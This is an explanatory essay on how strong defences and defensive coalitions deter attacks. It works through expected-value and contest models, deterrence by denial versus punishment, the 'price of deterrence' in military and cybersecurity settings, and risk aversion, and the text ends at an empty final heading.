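# How strong defences and defensive coalitions deter attack

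## What it means to deter an attack by defending

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by leading them to expect that they would be worse off if they did it. Strategists developed much of the theory during the Cold War, and most of them had nuclear retaliation in mind. But an agent can also deter attacks through its defences alone. If a state has fortified its border well, a neighbour that wants the land behind it may conclude that an invasion would use up a large army, might fail anyway, and could leave the neighbour weaker than before. The neighbour then doesn't invade, even though the state has threatened only to resist. The same reasoning applies to armed groups, firms and any other agents that can attack one another.

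Deterring an attack is different from stopping one. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder tried to join the two ideas in a single theory. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes Snyder's distinction that deterrence works on the enemy's "intentions", while defence reduces the enemy's "capability". Mueller (2018), in *Conventional Deterrence Redux*, says an opponent is deterred only if it chooses peace while still able to attack, which excludes one that stays peaceful because it has just lost its weapons to a surprise strike.

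### The attacker's decision

The usual account has the would-be attacker comparing two expected values. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, puts it in words: deterrence succeeds when the expected value of defying the defender falls below the expected value of complying. In symbols, an agent attacks if

pV − C − (1 − p)L > S

V is what the attacker gains if the attack succeeds, and p is the chance that it succeeds. C is what the attacker loses by carrying out the attack, whether or not it succeeds. L is what the attacker also loses if the attack fails, such as territory or a ruler's hold on power. S is what the attacker gets by staying at peace.

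C represents the resources an attack uses up, whether or not it succeeds. It equals k + ca, where k is a fixed cost the attacker must meet before its first unit of effort has any effect (a fleet, if the target is an island), a is the amount of effort, and c is the cost of each unit. The probability of success, p, represents the uncertainty of the outcome, since an attacker that may fail can count only a fraction of the prize. The term (1 − p)L represents the risk to what the attacker already has. A lower p therefore makes an attack less attractive both by making the prize less likely and by making the loss more likely.

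Suppose an attacker values the prize at 100, loses 20 by attacking whether or not it wins, loses another 50 if it fails, and neither gains nor loses from peace. If the attack succeeds with probability p, its expected value is 100p − 20 − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 70, which is positive only if p is above about 0.47. At p = 0.6, the attacker expects to gain 20. A defence that cuts p to 0.4 turns this into an expected loss of 10, even though the attacker would still win two times in five.

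The general threshold is (S + C + L)/(V + L), and a defender can raise it without changing the attacker's chance of success. If fortifications add 20 to the cost of the attack, the threshold rises from 0.47 to 0.60, and an attacker with a 0.6 chance of success no longer gains anything by attacking. If the cost of the attack stays the same but the loss from failure is 80 instead of 50, the threshold rises to 0.56.

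Mueller stresses that war has to look worse to an attacker than staying at peace (S), not just bad. In this example, an attacker that expects to lose 30 by staying at peace, perhaps because a rival is strangling its trade, will attack at any p above 0.27. Defences that frighten the other side can also lower S. This is one source of the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions make the other feel less safe.

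The inequality describes a unilateral attack, in which one agent strikes an opponent that would have left it alone. The attacker's predatory incentive is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. An agent may also gain by striking now if it expects an immediate attack (a preemptive incentive), or it may strike before an opponent grows stronger, if it expects that to happen (a preventive attack). In those cases, S no longer represents an undisturbed peace.

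### From effort to a chance of winning

So far p has been a given number, but both sides influence it by what they put into the fight. A contest success function is a formula that turns the efforts of attacker and defender into each side's chance of winning. In its common ratio form,

p = a^r/(a^r + d^r)

where a is the attacker's effort and d the defender's. Equal efforts give even odds. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a small advantage in effort changes the chance of winning. With r = 1, an attacker that puts in twice the defender's effort wins two times in three. With r = 3 it wins eight times in nine.

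To bring p down from 0.6 to 0.4, as in the example, a defender needs much less extra effort when decisiveness, r, is higher. If the attacker's effort stays fixed, the defender must multiply its own effort by 2.25 when r = 1, but only by 1.31 when r = 3. A real attacker can adjust its effort in reply, so deterrence requires at least enough defence that the attacker's best choice is still not to attack.

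Equal efforts do not always give the two sides equal odds. A defender in the mountains, for example, may need fewer troops than the invader. The offence-defence balance is how far the technology and terrain of a conflict favour the attacker over the defender at equal effort. A simple model represents this balance as a weight θ on the attacker's side, so the attacker's chance of winning is p = θa^r/(θa^r + d^r). If θ is 0.5, equal efforts give the attacker a one-in-three chance, which is too low to make the attack in the example worthwhile.

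Defenders can also pool their strength in a defensive coalition, whose members promise to help any member that is attacked. With r = 1 again, if an attacker has 3 units of effort and a lone defender has 2, p is 0.6. Partners that add 2.5 units to the defence reduce p to 0.4, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. But if the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the partners will stay away, its overall chance is 0.5 and the attack is worth 5 again.

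### Denial and punishment

In work published between 1959 and 1961, Snyder distinguished two ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, or makes the losses from carrying it out too great. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards. Snyder was writing about the Cold War, so for him denial meant forces that could keep an enemy from taking territory, and punishment meant nuclear weapons.

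The threat of punishment adds a term to the inequality. If H is the harm the defender threatens and q is the probability the attacker assigns to the defender carrying out the threat, the attacker must subtract qH from the value of attacking. An attacker that otherwise expects to gain 20 will be deterred by a threatened harm of 100 only if q is above 0.2.

Punishment is a weak deterrent mainly because the defender may not respond. Yamashita, drawing on Snyder's 1959 monograph, rates the probability of a response as generally low for punishment and high for denial, and the expected damage as high for punishment and low for denial. A state that answers an invasion with nuclear weapons may be hit with them in return, so it may well hesitate. The political scientist Alexander George based a condition for deterrence on the probability of a response. In the version Yamashita gives, the chance of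 a response times the attacker's costs and damage must exceed the chance of no response times the benefit of attacking. That fits punishment better than denial, because it leaves out attacks that meet resistance and still succeed.

Zagare (2023), in *Double Deterrence*, goes further and argues that classical deterrence theory contradicts itself, because it requires players to be rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they have to retaliate. Zagare can point to Bernard Brodie, one of the founders of the field, who wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect its victim to be "vindictive and irrational". The objection mostly doesn't apply to denial, since a defender that fights off an attack is protecting something it still has. But a small state with no chance of holding out might do better to surrender, and an attacker may count on that.

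### Whether the cost of fighting belongs to denial

Snyder thought that no perfectly sharp line could separate denial from punishment. One case that is hard to classify is a defender that cannot hope to win but can inflict heavy losses on the invader as it advances. Mueller calls this punishment, no different in kind from a threat to bomb the invader's homeland, and gives the territorial defence plans of Switzerland and Yugoslavia during the Cold War as examples. He uses "denial" to mean deterring an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, although he grants that preventing an enemy from winning almost always inflicts losses on it as well.

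Lupovici (2023), in *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs*, argues instead that costs play a significant role in denial too. The paper sorts strategies by whether the defender threatens to use offensive means and whether it would use them before or after the unwanted act. Schaub also distinguishes the costs an attacker incurs in overcoming resistance from those the defender imposes as punishment.

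A loss of 20 is equally bad for the attacker whether we call it denial or punishment. The distinction still matters for judging how credible a threat is, because an invader suffers losses crossing a minefield even if the defender makes no further decision, while its capital is bombed only if the defender then orders it. By that test, losses in battle count as denial, as they do in the definition above. Resistance to a long occupation is a borderline case, because people have to choose to keep fighting after their army has lost.

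There is some evidence that such losses deter by themselves. Mueller cites John Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence*, a study of twentieth-century conflicts, for the claim that modern states rarely start wars against each other unless they see a way to win quickly and with fairly small losses. States that foresee a long war of attrition generally hold back even if they expect to win it. If so, C can deter an attacker whose p is close to 1. Mueller adds that many states could have won easily and still did not attack, so a lasting peace is weak evidence that anyone's defences caused it.

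Some writers also stretch denial to include measures that soften the effects of an attack, as *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011), an essay on counterterrorism, does. It is clearer to treat these separately as resilience, which is the ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it, so that the attacker gains little even if it breaks through. Resilience can reduce V without changing p. In the example, cutting the prize from 100 to 60 makes the attack a losing bet at p = 0.6. The attacker expects to gain 36 from the prize, but to lose 20 in making the attack and another 20 through possible failure.

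### Dividing a budget between the two

In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) asks how a defender should split a limited military budget between denial and punishment. The defender divides its budget first, and the aggressor sees the division before choosing war or peace. Spending on denial counts against the aggressor's own forces in a contest whose outcome depends on the ratio between the two, while each unit of punishment lowers the aggressor's payoff from war by a fixed amount. The defender does not know exactly how much the aggressor values the status quo, so it can only make war less likely.

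In Nakao's numerical example r is 3, the aggressor's fighting strength is 2, victory is worth 5 to it, defeat costs it 5, and each unit of punishment costs it 2. Putting different budgets into the formulas gives these probabilities of peace:

| Defender's budget | All on punishment | All on denial | Best division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | all punishment |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | all denial |
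| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 2.86 on denial, 1.14 on punishment (0.97) |

The best policy switches from pure punishment to pure denial at a budget of 1.51. Above 2.86, every further unit should go to punishment. This follows from the shape of the contest function when r is above 1. The first units spent on denial add almost nothing against a much larger army. Returns rise steeply as the defender approaches its opponent's strength, then flatten once it is likely to win. Punishment brings the same return per unit throughout. Nakao illustrates the pattern with North Korea (punishment only), Germany, Italy and Japan (denial only) and the permanent members of the UN Security Council (both), but these examples are not much of a test.

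The advice to weak defenders depends heavily on r. If r is 1 in the same example, initial spending on denial raises the probability of peace at a rate of 0.5 per unit, against 0.2 for punishment, so even the weakest defender should start with denial. Nakao also assumes that punishment always follows an attack, which leaves out the problem of q, and that denial hurts the aggressor only by lowering its chance of winning. Both assumptions favour punishment. In an extension where the defender also cares about how a war would end, denial becomes the better choice at a budget of 0.98, since an army is still useful if deterrence fails.

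Spending on denial can also make the threat of punishment less credible. In *Denial and Punishment in Deterrence*, Di Lonardo, Kavakli and Tyson model leaders who differ in their resolve to retaliate. Leaders who lack this resolve can only hope to deter by strengthening their defences, so an enemy may read heavy investment in denial as a sign that they won't retaliate. If it is uncertain how well the new defences will work, the investment can weaken deterrence overall.

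### What kind of agent holds back

Strong defences can deter an attacker only if it compares its options, can take in information about what it faces, and has something to lose.

Schaub describes rational choice as weighing alternatives by their expected consequences and the agent's own preferences, so an attacker can compare options rationally even if its preferences are strange or hard to see from outside. Some leaders fight largely because a war may unite a divided country. Such a leader still weighs costs and benefits, but a defender that considers only the battlefield will misjudge them. In the running example, if the fighting itself brings the leader domestic support worth 20, this cancels the cost of the attack and lowers the threshold from 0.47 to 0.33.

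A defence can deter an attack only if the potential attacker knows about it, though an unknown defence can still defeat one. Darnell, in *Deterrence in Counter Terrorism*, quotes two conditions from the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva: the target must understand the threat, and costs and benefits must sufficiently influence its decisions. *Deterring the Undeterrable* applies a similar test to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States had made no credible threat against al-Qaeda beforehand, and Osama bin Laden had taken a series of Western withdrawals as proof of weakness. The essay concludes that the United States had failed to apply deterrence, and rejects the view that al-Qaeda was immune to it. The history is consistent with that conclusion, but it cannot show that a clearer threat would have worked.

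Schelling points out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a threat coerces only if the target can avoid the pain by complying. Someone facing certain death either way has no choice to make. Deterrence by denial requires the attacker to have only a little to lose. An attacker with nothing at stake beyond the attack itself (L = 0) still needs a chance of success above 0.20 in the example, because it has to spend 20 to try. Any chance is enough only if it also places no value on what it spends. Terrorist groups without territory or a capital city can therefore still be deterred. *Deterring the Undeterrable* lists operational success, popular sympathy, freedom of movement and safe havens among the things they value.

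## How much defence makes an attack unprofitable

A defence deters an attack once even the best attack available would leave the attacker worse off than peace. We can calculate the smallest defence that does this if we specify who moves first and how effort affects the chance of winning.

Suppose the defender builds first, and the attacker sees the result before deciding whether and how hard to attack. This order suits border forts, which take years to build and then stay where they are. Suppose also that r = 1, so that the attacker wins with probability a/(a + d). To keep the algebra short, let peace be worth nothing to the attacker (S = 0), and let a failed attack cost it only what it spent (L = 0). A unit of defence costs the defender 1, so c is the attacker's cost per unit of effort relative to the defender's.

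### Deriving the price

An attacker that puts in effort a expects to gain

Va/(a + d) − ca − k

One more unit of effort adds about Vd/(a + d)² to the first term and costs c. The attacker does best where these two are equal, which happens at

a = √(Vd/c) − d

Putting this back into the first expression gives the value of the best possible attack:

(√V − √(cd))² − k

This value falls as d rises, and it reaches zero at

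d = (√V − √k)²/c

With V = 100 and c = 1, the defence needed to deter an attack is 100 if there is no fixed cost, 64 if k = 4, and 25 if k = 25. At d = 64, the attacker's best plan is to spend 16 on effort and win one time in five. The expected prize of 20 only just covers the 16 and the fixed cost of 4.

Deterrence takes so much defence at k = 0 because small raids can still be profitable. Against a defence of 81, an attacker can spend 9, win one time in ten, and gain 1 on average. To make even the smallest raid unprofitable, the defender has to spend 100, the full value of the prize to the attacker. A fixed cost of 1 cancels the gain from the raid just described and lowers the defence needed from 100 to 81.

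Even a small fixed cost therefore greatly reduces the defence needed to deter an attack. Adding one unit to that cost reduces the defence needed by nearly four units at k = 4, but by only about one at k = 25. A defender that can make attacks harder to begin, for instance by demolishing the only bridge, should usually do that before thickening its walls.

Halving the unit cost c doubles the defence needed, from 64 to 128 at k = 4. Terrain that makes the attacker's effort half as effective (θ = 0.5) halves the defence needed.

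More defence can lead to a larger attack. With V = 100 and c = 1, the attacker's best effort rises from 16 to 25 as defence increases from 4 to 25, then falls back to 16 at a defence of 64. The attacker's chance of winning falls throughout, from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2. A defender that has just started building may therefore see heavier attacks and could wrongly conclude that its defences are failing.

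### When the price is worth paying

A defender can also accept an attack and fight it. Suppose the defender values the prize at 100 too, and c = 1. If it spends d and the attacker makes its best response, the defender keeps the prize with probability √d/10 and nets 10√d − d on average. This is highest at d = 25, where the attacker also spends 25, each side wins half the time, and the defender nets 25.

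Deterring the attack instead nets the defender 100 minus the price:

| Fixed cost of attack, k | Price of deterrence | Defender's net gain from deterring | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | accept the attack |
| 1 | 81 | 19 | accept the attack |
| 4 | 64 | 36 | deter |
| 25 | 25 | 75 | deter |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | no defence needed |

The defender does equally well by deterring an attack or fighting when the attacker's fixed cost, k, is about 1.8. At that point, deterrence costs 75 and leaves the defender with 25, the same as a fight. If k is 100 or more, attacking is never profitable, even against an undefended target. Between 1.8 and 100, the defender builds enough defence to deter the attack. Below 1.8, it accepts the attack and defends itself only in part.

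In *Fifty-Four Forty or Fight*, Grossman finds that territorial disputes can end in much the same three ways: an unfortified border, a fortified but peaceful one, or armed conflict. In a related paper, Grossman asks why even peaceful settlements rarely leave a border unfortified, and assumes that states settle only if each expects more from the settlement than from war and can credibly promise not to attack. The regimes above suggest that these promises matter so much because, without them, an unfortified border needs a fixed cost as large as the prize, which few neighbours on land can count on.

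The break-even point changes if the two sides value the prize differently. If the defender values it at 200 and the attacker at 100, the defender will spend the full 100 on defence even when k = 0. This may be common, since people often care more about keeping their own capital than a neighbour cares about taking it.

Destruction also makes deterrence more attractive. *Deterrence in contests* (2013) states as a general rule that rational agents choose deterrence only if the contest is destructive. In the model above, if a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, the attacker can win only 80. With no fixed cost, the defender must spend 80 to deter it and nets 20, the same as it would net by fighting over the damaged prize. If more than a fifth would be lost, deterrence is the better choice. But in this model, a modest fixed cost or a higher stake for the defender can also make deterrence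 the better choice, even without destruction.

Deterrence can be the defender's best choice and still use up more resources overall than a fight. At k = 4, deterrence uses up 64, while a fight would use up 54 (25 on each side plus the fixed cost of 4). The defender prefers deterrence because it then keeps the whole prize. Once k exceeds 6.25, deterrence uses up less in total than a fight would, and this threshold is lower if fighting destroys anything.

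### How decisiveness changes the price

The choice r = 1 was convenient, but a lot depends on it. For any other r, and with no fixed cost, let x be the ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's. Attack is unprofitable if

Vx^r/(1 + x^r) ≤ cdx

for every x. When r is above 1, the hardest case for the defender is the one where x^r = r − 1. The price of deterrence is then V/c multiplied by

s^s(1 − s)^(1 − s), where s = 1/r

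With c = 1, this is the price as a share of V. It is lowest at r = 2, where the defender needs to spend half the value of the prize. The next table gives the price for V = 100 and c = 1. The last column shows the chance that the attacker's best attack succeeds when the defender spends exactly the price at k = 4.

| Decisiveness, r | Price at k = 0 | Price at k = 4 | Best attack's chance of success (k = 4) |
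| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | no finite defence is enough | 532 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 100 | 64 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 53 | 47 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 50 | 46 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 53 | 50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 72 | 69 | 0.90 |

The attacker's best plan is different at each end of the table. When r is low, a small raid has a fair chance of success for its size, so the defender has to deter small raids. When r is high, small raids are hopeless, but an attacker that commits somewhat more than the defender wins almost every time. The defender must then commit enough that outspending it would take nearly the full value of the prize. When r is about 2, neither plan works well.

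Fixed costs matter mostly at low r, where they make small raids unprofitable. With r = 0.5 and no fixed cost (k = 0), an attack can be profitable even against a defence of 10,000, a hundred times the prize. An attacker that spends 0.25 wins about one time in 200, so its expected winnings are about 0.5 and its expected profit is about 0.25. A fixed cost of 0.25 would remove that profit. At r = 10, by contrast, a fixed cost of 4 lowers the defence needed to deter an attack by only about 3.

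Decisiveness also affects whether deterrence is worthwhile. At r = 1 with no fixed cost, a defender with an equal stake does better to accept the attack. At r = 2, it can deter the attack by spending 50 and keep 50, whereas accepting an attack nets it at most about 4. Deterrence becomes the better choice once r exceeds about 1.08. So the advice to accept some attacks when k = 0 holds only if small advantages in effort have little effect on who wins.

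In a decisive contest, a defender gains little by spending only part of what deterrence requires. With r = 2, spending half that amount (25) leaves the attacker with a 72% chance of winning, and the defender nets less than 3. Similarly, in Nakao's example with r = 3, the first units a weak defender spent on denial added almost nothing.

### Success that depends on the difference in effort

All these results use the ratio of the two efforts, so a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls this a crucial flaw, because two sides choosing at the same time can never both stay unarmed. If neither spent anything and they split the prize, either could raise its share from 50% to 100% with a trivial effort.

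Hirshleifer's alternative makes success depend on the difference between the efforts:

p = 1/(1 + e^(h(d − a)))

The number h sets how much each extra unit of advantage counts. (Hirshleifer calls it k, but k already stands for the fixed cost of attack above.) Under the difference form, an unarmed side keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize. Hirshleifer thinks this is reasonable because finding and carrying off the spoils takes effort even when nobody resists. The ratio form fits an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and weapons keep their effect, while the difference form fits fights with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

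With the difference form, zero effort on both sides can be an equilibrium. Take V = 100 and h = 0.04. At equal effort, one more unit raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 1 and costs 1. The gain per unit is never larger than that, so neither side has a reason to arm, and each nets 50. One side can also submit while the other arms. If one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing. The second side still has a 6.7% share, for a net gain of 6.7. Later work suggests that such outcomes are not rare. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that at most one player makes any effort when chance plays a medium or large part in the outcome.

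Hirshleifer leaves aside the case where one side moves first. The same formula can still give the amount of defence needed to deter an attack, provided we count the small share that a rival keeps when it makes no effort. With h = 0.04, the defender needs no defence when the prize is worth 100, but about 125 when it is worth 200. In the ratio form with r = 1 and no fixed cost, the defender needs 100 and 200. Peace at zero effort also differs between the two settings, because Hirshleifer's two sides divide the prize equally, which suits a disputed territory better than a town that one of them already holds.

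Some military evidence favours the difference form, or else a high r. An army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. In the difference form, returns to extra effort rise until the two sides are equal, while in the ratio form with r = 3 they begin to fall when a side reaches 79% of its opponent's effort. Hirshleifer cites T. N. Dupuy's work on battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, where returns began to fall when the two sides were close to equal. However, this evidence comes from battles between armies already at war, and a whole campaign may be less decisive than its battles.

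### When the attacker can keep trying

Someone breaking into a computer system can often try again after failing. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, analyse this case with a model adapted from one that analysts posed at the RAND Corporation around 1951, for the deployment of weapons. The defender moves first and spends money to lower s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker then decides how many attempts to make. If it makes y independent attempts, at least one succeeds with probability

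1 − (1 − s)^y

Suppose each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability s, and a breach is worth V. The attacker gives up once s is no higher than 1 − e^(−c/V). If V is 10 and c is 1, this threshold is 0.095. More than ten attempts would cost more than the breach is worth, and at this threshold even ten would bring less than one success on average. Ebel and Mitra call the defence spending needed to reach the threshold the "Price of Deterrence".

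In their example, each attempt on the undefended system has a 0.75 chance of success, and z units of defence reduce this to 0.75/(z + 1). A breach costs the defender 10, and both sides pay 1 per unit of effort. Deterring the attacker takes 6.88 units of defence. As in the contest above, the attacker at first responds to better defences by trying harder, raising its effort from about 1.9 units against the undefended system to 3.68 against 2.15 units of defence. Its effort then falls, reaching zero at 6.88 units of defence.

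Ebel and Mitra compare their result with a well-known rule from Gordon and Loeb. In the Gordon-Loeb model, security spending lowers the chance of a breach, but attackers do not adjust to it. For a wide class of security technologies, the defender should then never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without that spending. In the example, that loss is 7.5, so the limit is 2.8 and the optimal spending in their model is 1.74. But if the defender spent that amount, an attacker that adjusted its effort in response would still get in 69% of the time. The defender's total expected cost would be 8.6, compared with 6.88 if it spent enough to deter the attack.

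This difference comes from the last part of the spending. In the one-sided model, each extra unit of security does less than the one before, so the defender stops spending early. When the attacker responds to defences, spending past a certain point also reduces the number of attempted attacks, eventually to zero. A defender that stops halfway has bought some security but still faces a determined attacker.

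Ebel and Mitra find that the defender's best policy always takes one of three forms, which they call "all in", "some" and "none". All in means paying the price of deterrence. Which policy is best depends on how vulnerable the system was to begin with, and the changes can be abrupt. In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and earns the attacker $70,000, and each attempt costs $3,500. Their formulas give these results:

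- If an attempt on the original system succeeds less than about 65% of the time, the defender should go all in. Near that point this costs about $95,000.
- From about 65% to 92%, it should spend nothing.
- Above 92%, it should spend a few hundred dollars.

A real company could not measure its vulnerability well enough to know which side of 65% it was on. Choosing the wrong policy would cost it little on average, because the two policies have almost the same expected cost near that point. But under one policy the company would see no attacks, while under the other it would almost certainly have a breach. A company that can recover cheaply from a breach has less reason to spend enough to deter attacks.

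The model also assumes that the defender faces only one attacker and knows what a breach is worth to that attacker and what each attempt costs. If there were several attackers, the defender would need enough defence to deter the one with the most to gain relative to its costs. Uncertainty may weaken deterrence more than extra attackers would. In *The fragility of deterrence in conflicts*, Denter and Sisak (2015) start from a contest in which deterrence works under complete information, and find that its chances of success fall rapidly once states are uncertain about each other's resolve.

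### Cheap attacks and expensive defences

When each attempt costs the attacker less, deterrence can cost the defender more than it is worth. In Ebel and Mitra's first example, lowering the cost of an attempt from 1 to 0.5 would raise the cost of deterrence from 6.88 to 14.4. The defender stands to lose only 10, so its best policy would switch from full deterrence to spending nothing on defence.

In *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics*, Dar (2026) examines recent conflicts, including the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which attackers used cheap drones against defenders with expensive interceptors. Dar measures the imbalance by the cost-exchange ratio, the cost of an interception divided by the cost of the weapon it stops. Russia makes its Geran-2 attack drones in large numbers, and even when Ukraine shoots down every drone in a raid, it uses up some of its interceptors.

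If an interceptor costs ten times as much as a drone and the two are equally effective units of effort, then c = 0.1. In the ratio contest with r = 1, a defender would have to spend 1,000 to deter attacks on a target worth 100 if k = 0, or 640 if k = 4. A defender who also values the target at 100 would instead accept the attacks, spend 2.5 on defence, and lose 95% of the time. The contest is only a rough picture of air defence, but it shows why an attacker with cheap weapons is hard to deter by interception alone.

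An attacker's fixed costs protect the defender less than one might expect in a long campaign. A state without a drone factory must consider the high cost of building one before it starts. Once the factory is running, that money is already spent, and only the cost of the next raid affects the decision to launch it.

Defenders can respond by making their effort cheaper. Dar describes layered defences that use guns against drones where possible, then medium-range missiles, and keep the most advanced systems for the most dangerous threats. If guns reduced the cost of an interception to that of a drone, c would return to 1 and the cost of deterrence would fall by nine tenths. But guns can't stop everything, and attackers send drones in large numbers partly to force the defender to choose which to engage and with what.

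Firing an expensive missile at a cheap drone is worthwhile if the drone would otherwise destroy a power station, so a defender can't decide whether to fire from the cost-exchange ratio alone. But the attacker's decision to launch another raid depends on what its own drones cost and how many get through, so a defender can still fail to deter the next raid even if every shot it fires is worthwhile.

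Dar argues that the strain becomes dangerous when the defender uses interceptors faster than industry can replace them, because the defender must then accept more risk or escalate. Target value, adaptation and help from allies can all reduce the pressure. The argument concerns long conventional wars, and the war in Ukraine was already under way when the drone campaign began. The campaign is therefore better evidence on whether air defences can discourage another raid than on whether they can prevent a war.

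### What secure property costs its owner

So far the prize has had a fixed value, but a defender may also produce what attackers want. Economists have used such contests to study property where no police or courts protect it. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications and look for conditions under which nobody invests in weapons and everyone's property is fully secure. In their model, people fight over resources that already exist. Kolmar, in *Perfectly secure property rights and production inefficiencies in Tullock contests*, points out that this makes defence pure waste from society's point of view, since it affects only who owns the resources.

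Kolmar's model adds production. One person produces goods and defends them, and a second may try to take them. If the producer chooses their defences first, and defence is effective enough compared with attack, the second person does not attack and the producer keeps everything. The producer still produces too little, because their defences are just strong enough to deter an attack on what they have, and producing more would make an attack worthwhile unless they also added defences.

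With r = 1, c = 1 and k = 4, raising V from 100 to 101 raises the price of deterrence derived earlier from 64 to 64.8, so the owner has to spend about 0.8 of each extra unit it produces on keeping the whole secure. This works like an 80% tax on additional output, even though nobody steals anything. With k = 25, the rate is 50%.

Kolmar also questions whether the defender would choose to move first. When the attacker and defender can decide the order themselves, the less effective one always moves first, and both prefer this. So if defence is more effective than attack, the attacker moves first, and the result is open conflict.

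In the earlier contest, an owner can gain more from a fight than from complete security. Take V = 100, r = 1, c = 2 and no fixed cost. If the owner moves first, it can deter the attack by spending 50, which leaves it with 50 and the attacker with nothing. If the attacker moves first, its best choice is 6.25 units of effort. The owner responds with 18.75 and wins three times in four, so it nets 56.25 and the attacker nets 12.5. Both do better than under deterrence because together they spend less.

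For this to work, the attacker has to commit to a small attack and keep to it after seeing the defender's response. A thief or an invading army can usually add to its effort later, and most walls are already standing when an attacker arrives. In those cases the defender moves first, even if both sides would have preferred a different order.

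## Uncertain outcomes, possible losses and the attacker's beliefs

So far the attacker has been risk-neutral, meaning it compares average outcomes and doesn't care how widely they vary. An agent that could lose much of what it owns is usually more cautious. If it is risk-averse, it turns down some gambles that would leave it richer on average, so a defence can deter it even when it would gain on average by attacking.

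### Odds, spread and stakes

A defence can lower the attacker's chance of winning, widen the spread between the attacker's best and worst outcomes, or put more of the attacker's existing wealth at stake. These effects work differently, though all three are easily grouped together as "risk".

Suppose an attacker has wealth of 100, and an attack will either win it 60 or lose it 60. A risk-neutral attacker goes ahead if its chance of success, p, is above 0.5. Now suppose that its utility (how much it values an outcome) is the logarithm of its wealth, so that it values every doubling of wealth equally. It attacks only if

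p ln 160 + (1 − p) ln 40 > ln 100

which requires p above 0.66. At p = 0.6, attacking would leave it with 112 on average, but it values that gamble only as much as a certain 92, so it keeps its 100. It would attack if it could have the 112 for certain, so uncertainty alone deters it.

A narrower spread of outcomes removes this effect. If success wins 30 and failure loses 15, the average gain at p = 0.6 is still 12, but the cautious attacker now values the gamble as much as 110 for certain, and attacks.

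Putting more at stake raises the chance of success that either attacker needs, and it affects the cautious one more. In this table, success always wins 60:

| Loss if the attack fails | Risk-neutral attacker needs p above | Attacker with logarithmic utility needs p above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 95 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.63 | attacks only if certain to win |

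The last entry is extreme because logarithmic utility treats losing everything as infinitely bad. But a government may well refuse to accept even a small risk of its own destruction for a prize it would otherwise fight for.

How much risk aversion deters an attacker depends on the size of the possible loss relative to the attacker's wealth. An attacker with logarithmic utility and wealth of 1,000 will risk 60 to win 60 if its probability of winning is above 0.515, while a risk-neutral attacker would need a probability above 0.5. A defender therefore can't expect much help from risk aversion when a great power is considering a small raid.

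### Why constant fighting is unstable

The danger of injury can also limit fighting among agents that don't calculate. In the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith and colleagues developed in the 1970s, pairs of animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes a show of strength but gives way if its opponent fights. When two Doves meet, each gets half the prize on average. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win V or to be injured and lose L, so its average payoff is (V − L)/2.

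If the value of the prize (V) is 60 and the loss from injury (L) is 100, Hawks that meet only other Hawks lose an average of 20 per encounter. A Dove among them neither gains nor loses anything, so it does better and Doves spread. Always fighting is therefore unstable whenever L exceeds V.

A population of Doves is unstable too, because a lone Hawk would take the whole 60 every time. The population settles where the two types do equally well, with a share of Hawks equal to V/L, or 60% here. Two Hawks then meet and fight in 36% of encounters. Raising L, the loss from injury, makes fights much rarer but does not end them. If L were 300, only 20% of the population would be Hawks, and fights would break out in 4% of encounters.

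Fighting can stop altogether if each animal fights for what it already holds and gives way when it is the intruder. An animal that follows this rule and is the owner half the time gains 30 per encounter on average. An animal among them that always fought would gain 60 as an owner but lose 20 as an intruder, for an average of 20. The rule prevents fights because owners are willing to fight and the loss from injury is greater than the value of the prize. If the loss from injury were only 40, always fighting would gain 35 on average and would spread.

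### Attackers that prefer the gamble

Possible losses deter an attacker only if peace would leave it better off than a failed attack. Suppose the cautious attacker in the first example expects its wealth to fall from 100 to 50 if it stays at peace. It will now attack at any p above 0.16, even though it is as risk-averse as before. If peace would leave it with less than the 40 it would have after a failed attack, it would attack even with no chance of winning. Expected decline also motivates preventive attacks on rising rivals.

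A ruler may also need a large success to stay in power. If a ruler needs at least 150 to stay in power and cares only about that, keeping 100 is no better than falling to 40, and any chance of reaching 160 is worth taking. More defences will not deter this ruler unless they make success impossible.

Some leaders have little to lose from war because other people suffer the losses. Fearon (1995) regards this as an important cause of war, although *Rationalist Explanations for War* deals with states that act as single agents. Fearon doubts that many leaders enjoy risk for its own sake, because such a leader would keep accepting gambles until the state and its regime were gone. He allows that Hitler may have been an exception.

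If attackers are desperate more often than they are reckless, a defender may do better to improve a potential attacker's prospects at peace than to build more defences. In the example, raising the attacker's wealth at peace from 50 to 80 raises the chance of success it needs before attacking from 0.16 to 0.5. But other potential attackers may learn that they can gain by threatening war.

### Quick victories and long wars

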